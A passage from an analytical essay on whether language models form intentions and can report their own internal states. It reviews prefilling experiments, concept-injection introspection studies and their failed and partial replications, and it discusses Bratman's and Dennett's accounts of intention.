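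The replacement also avoids one objection to the steering experiments, which is that the researcher may have picked the wrong features. But it was done in one small model and only at the line break, so the rhyme information could have reached the end of the line from the earlier rhyme word. Jacopin says that he failed to recover the original finding, not that he refuted it.

None of these studies tests whether a model finds another way to reach a goal when the first is blocked. In the carrot poem, an experimenter could wait until the model had represented "rabbit" as its ending, then insert a few words that spoil the planned line, such as "His doctor warned him of". A model committed to "rabbit" should still find a way to end with that word, while one that is only ready to produce a certain sound could just as easily end with "this habit". The experimenter would also need to show that the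 original choice still affected the ending after the insertion, because the model might choose again from the new text.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

Prefilling, in which a developer or user writes the beginning of a model's reply, can also test whether the model distinguishes what it was going to say from what someone else made it say. Lindsey (2025) used this on several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

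In one experiment, a researcher showed a model a sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly, and asked which word came to mind. He forced the model to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models typically called it an accident. But when he added a vector for "bread" to the activations at the words of the sentence, before the forced reply, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it.

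The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words. The 2026 version of the paper lists three conditions: no added vector, a vector for the forced word, and a vector for some other word. Another model counted how often the response disowned the word. Lindsey plots these rates without stating them in the text, and describes the drop as significant within a certain range of layers, with the largest effect just past the middle of the network. Adding the vector after the forced reply had no similar effect, so it wasn't enough for the concept to be active when the model answered the question. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops, but that comparison uses each model's largest drop across all layers and strengths, which makes small effects look bigger than they are.

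Lindsey describes the model as checking its earlier "intentions", but explains that he means its stored predictions of the next word. A prediction isn't a commitment, and the experiment doesn't test for one, because it gives the model no obstacle to overcome or rival plan to reject. The vector may also have made "bread" seem naturally associated with the sentence, so that the model judged the word likely rather than intended.

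The text alone determines a standard transformer's stored keys and values, so if the model would have written "bread" anyway, they contain no record of whether someone else inserted it. The model can only estimate how well the word fits what it would have written.

Accepting a word as one's own isn't proof of intention in people either. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice the swap, and many explained why they had chosen the face they had actually rejected.

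Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, extended the idea from single words to topics. They gave Llama 3.1 70B open-ended requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". Across 50 attempts at each request, the instruction-tuned model wrote about far fewer topics than the version without instruction tuning. They interpret this as the tuned model settling on a topic before it writes the first word.

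They then let the model answer freely and asked whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. Before it replied, they replaced the stored keys and values for the user's request with those from a specific request, "Describe haggis". The model now wrongly reported a prefill. This worked at some point in the response for all eight kinds of topic they tried. The reverse replacement made the model overlook real prefills. For the five kinds of topic tested this way, the probability of reporting a prefill fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 for four and to 0.16 for the fifth.

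G. and Lindsey conclude that the stored values contain the model's intended topic. But those values also represent what the user asked for. An answer about pizza doesn't fit a request to describe haggis, so the model may have been comparing its answer with the request rather than with a plan. A better test would take the values from another run of the same open-ended request in which steering had led the model to choose a different food.

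Models also detect inserted text without needing access to their own states. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes one that suspected tampering because spaces were missing after punctuation, which any careful reader could have noticed. When the inserted answer was in an earlier turn, models tended to return to their usual preference without comment. If they had been committed to the inserted answer, they would have kept to it, and if they had remembered choosing differently, they should have objected. Their behavior looks more like a stable preference that they work out again each time.

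### What a model's reports about its own mode are worth

Modes and intentions would be much easier to identify if a model could report them. Lindsey tested a basic version of this ability by telling models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asking whether they detected one and what it was about. In the main test, each injected vector represented a single word.

Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before or while naming the concept, so that it could not have inferred the concept from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one.

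In this setting, a correct report is strong evidence of an injection, while a denial is weak evidence against one. Suppose the prior probability of an injection is 50%. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3% even with no false alarms in 100 trials. At that rate, a report would still raise the probability of an injection to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.03), or 87%. A failure to report one would lower it only to about 45%.

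Questions about a mode would be less specific. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. If half the trials have an injection, a "yes" raises the probability of one from 50% to only 68%. Of the 50 responses with an injection, 2 suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

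An independent attempt to repeat the main experiment on Llama 3.1 405B failed, with no successes in 400 trials with an injection and no false alarms in 80 without one. Weak injections left the text coherent but didn't visibly change its subject, while strong ones made the model repeat the concept in garbled sentences. The attempt tested only two concepts and used a version of the model with its weights stored at reduced precision, either of which may have contributed to the failure.

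Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used 821 concepts and had more success with the same model in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. The table gives their results for Llama and the large open model Qwen3 235B, as percentages of the responses coherent enough to judge.

| | Noticed an injection, best layer | Named the concept, best layer | False alarms without an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
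| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |

The two results for Llama conflict less than they seem to. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results at layer 30 of 126, and at layer 80 the model named the concept only 0.7% of the time. The failed attempt used layers 70 to 100, which include the depth that had worked best in Claude. At a 0.7% success rate, 400 trials would produce no successes about 6% of the time if every response were coherent, and about 25% of the time if half were. The failure still shows that the depth that works in Claude may not work in other models.

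Lederman and Mahowald's main finding is that a model can detect that something is wrong without identifying the injected concept. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong answers should have been related to it. In Qwen, stopping the injection before the model began to answer hardly changed how often it detected one, but in the later layers it greatly reduced how often the model named the right concept. Naming the concept therefore seems to depend largely on the injection making the model more likely to mention it.

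Some of the detections may also come from a tendency to say yes to odd questions. In 29% of trials at one setting, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections more often than it made either of these claims, so this tendency doesn't explain the whole effect.

Researchers still disagree about how much a general bias toward "yes" explains models' detection of injected concepts. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that interventions shift models toward affirmative answers, and that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to their input. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds such a bias hard to reconcile with its results and traces detection to training on preferred and rejected answers, but warns that the setting is highly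 artificial. *Latent Introspection* (2026) finds that responses can carry information about which concept was injected, even after the injection has stopped. It allows that the concept may simply persist in the activations, where later processing reads it.

A model's report about a framing-like mode would probably be weaker evidence than these results suggest. An injected concept is anomalous because nothing in the text accounts for it, but caution is a normal response to a legal notice, so an anomaly detector might not flag it. If the model reported that the notice had made it cautious, it could have inferred this from the notice's text. An experimenter could check by giving the same transcript to a second model and asking how the first would respond. If the second model was just as accurate, the first model's report would not be evidence that it had access to its own state.

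### Predicting an agent and interpreting its plans

An interpretationist attributes beliefs and desires according to how well they predict behaviour, and can attribute intentions in the same way. Daniel Dennett's example is a chess computer. Its opponent can predict many of its moves without knowing anything about the program, by assuming that it wants to win and asking what a sensible player would do. If assuming that a travel assistant intends to get someone to Porto predicts that it will find a bus, leave time for the journey and turn down the jazz cruise, the interpretationist has good reason to attribute that intention.

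The opposing argument is that planning a few words ahead doesn't amount to commitment. The short time span alone doesn't settle this, since a person reaching for a cup has an intention that lasts a second. A stronger version of the argument uses another of Bratman's examples. Someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both. He can sensibly try for both, because that improves his chance of hitting one, but he can't sensibly intend to hit both. So a target can guide what he does without his intending to hit it. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" may be like these targets, since both can influence the line even though it can end on only one of those words.

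The interpretationist can test for an intention, because intentions and desires predict different behaviour. Suppose two concerts are equally good and the model picks the one in Porto over the one in Coimbra. The experimenter then improves the Coimbra option slightly, for example by offering a seat one row closer. A system that only compares the options will switch to Coimbra, while one with an intention will usually keep to Porto because the improvement is too small to justify reconsidering. It will reconsider, however, if the Porto concert moves to a hall the traveller can't enter.

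The argument from short-range planning is weaker for agents that write out a plan and work on it for hours. Such an agent could replace a failed tool, reject a conflicting task and stop when the user no longer needs the result. On Bratman's account, that would be good evidence of an intention, even if the plan existed only in the agent's notes. But the intention would then belong to the agent working with its notes, and we could not identify it just by finding a persistent mode in the model's activations.
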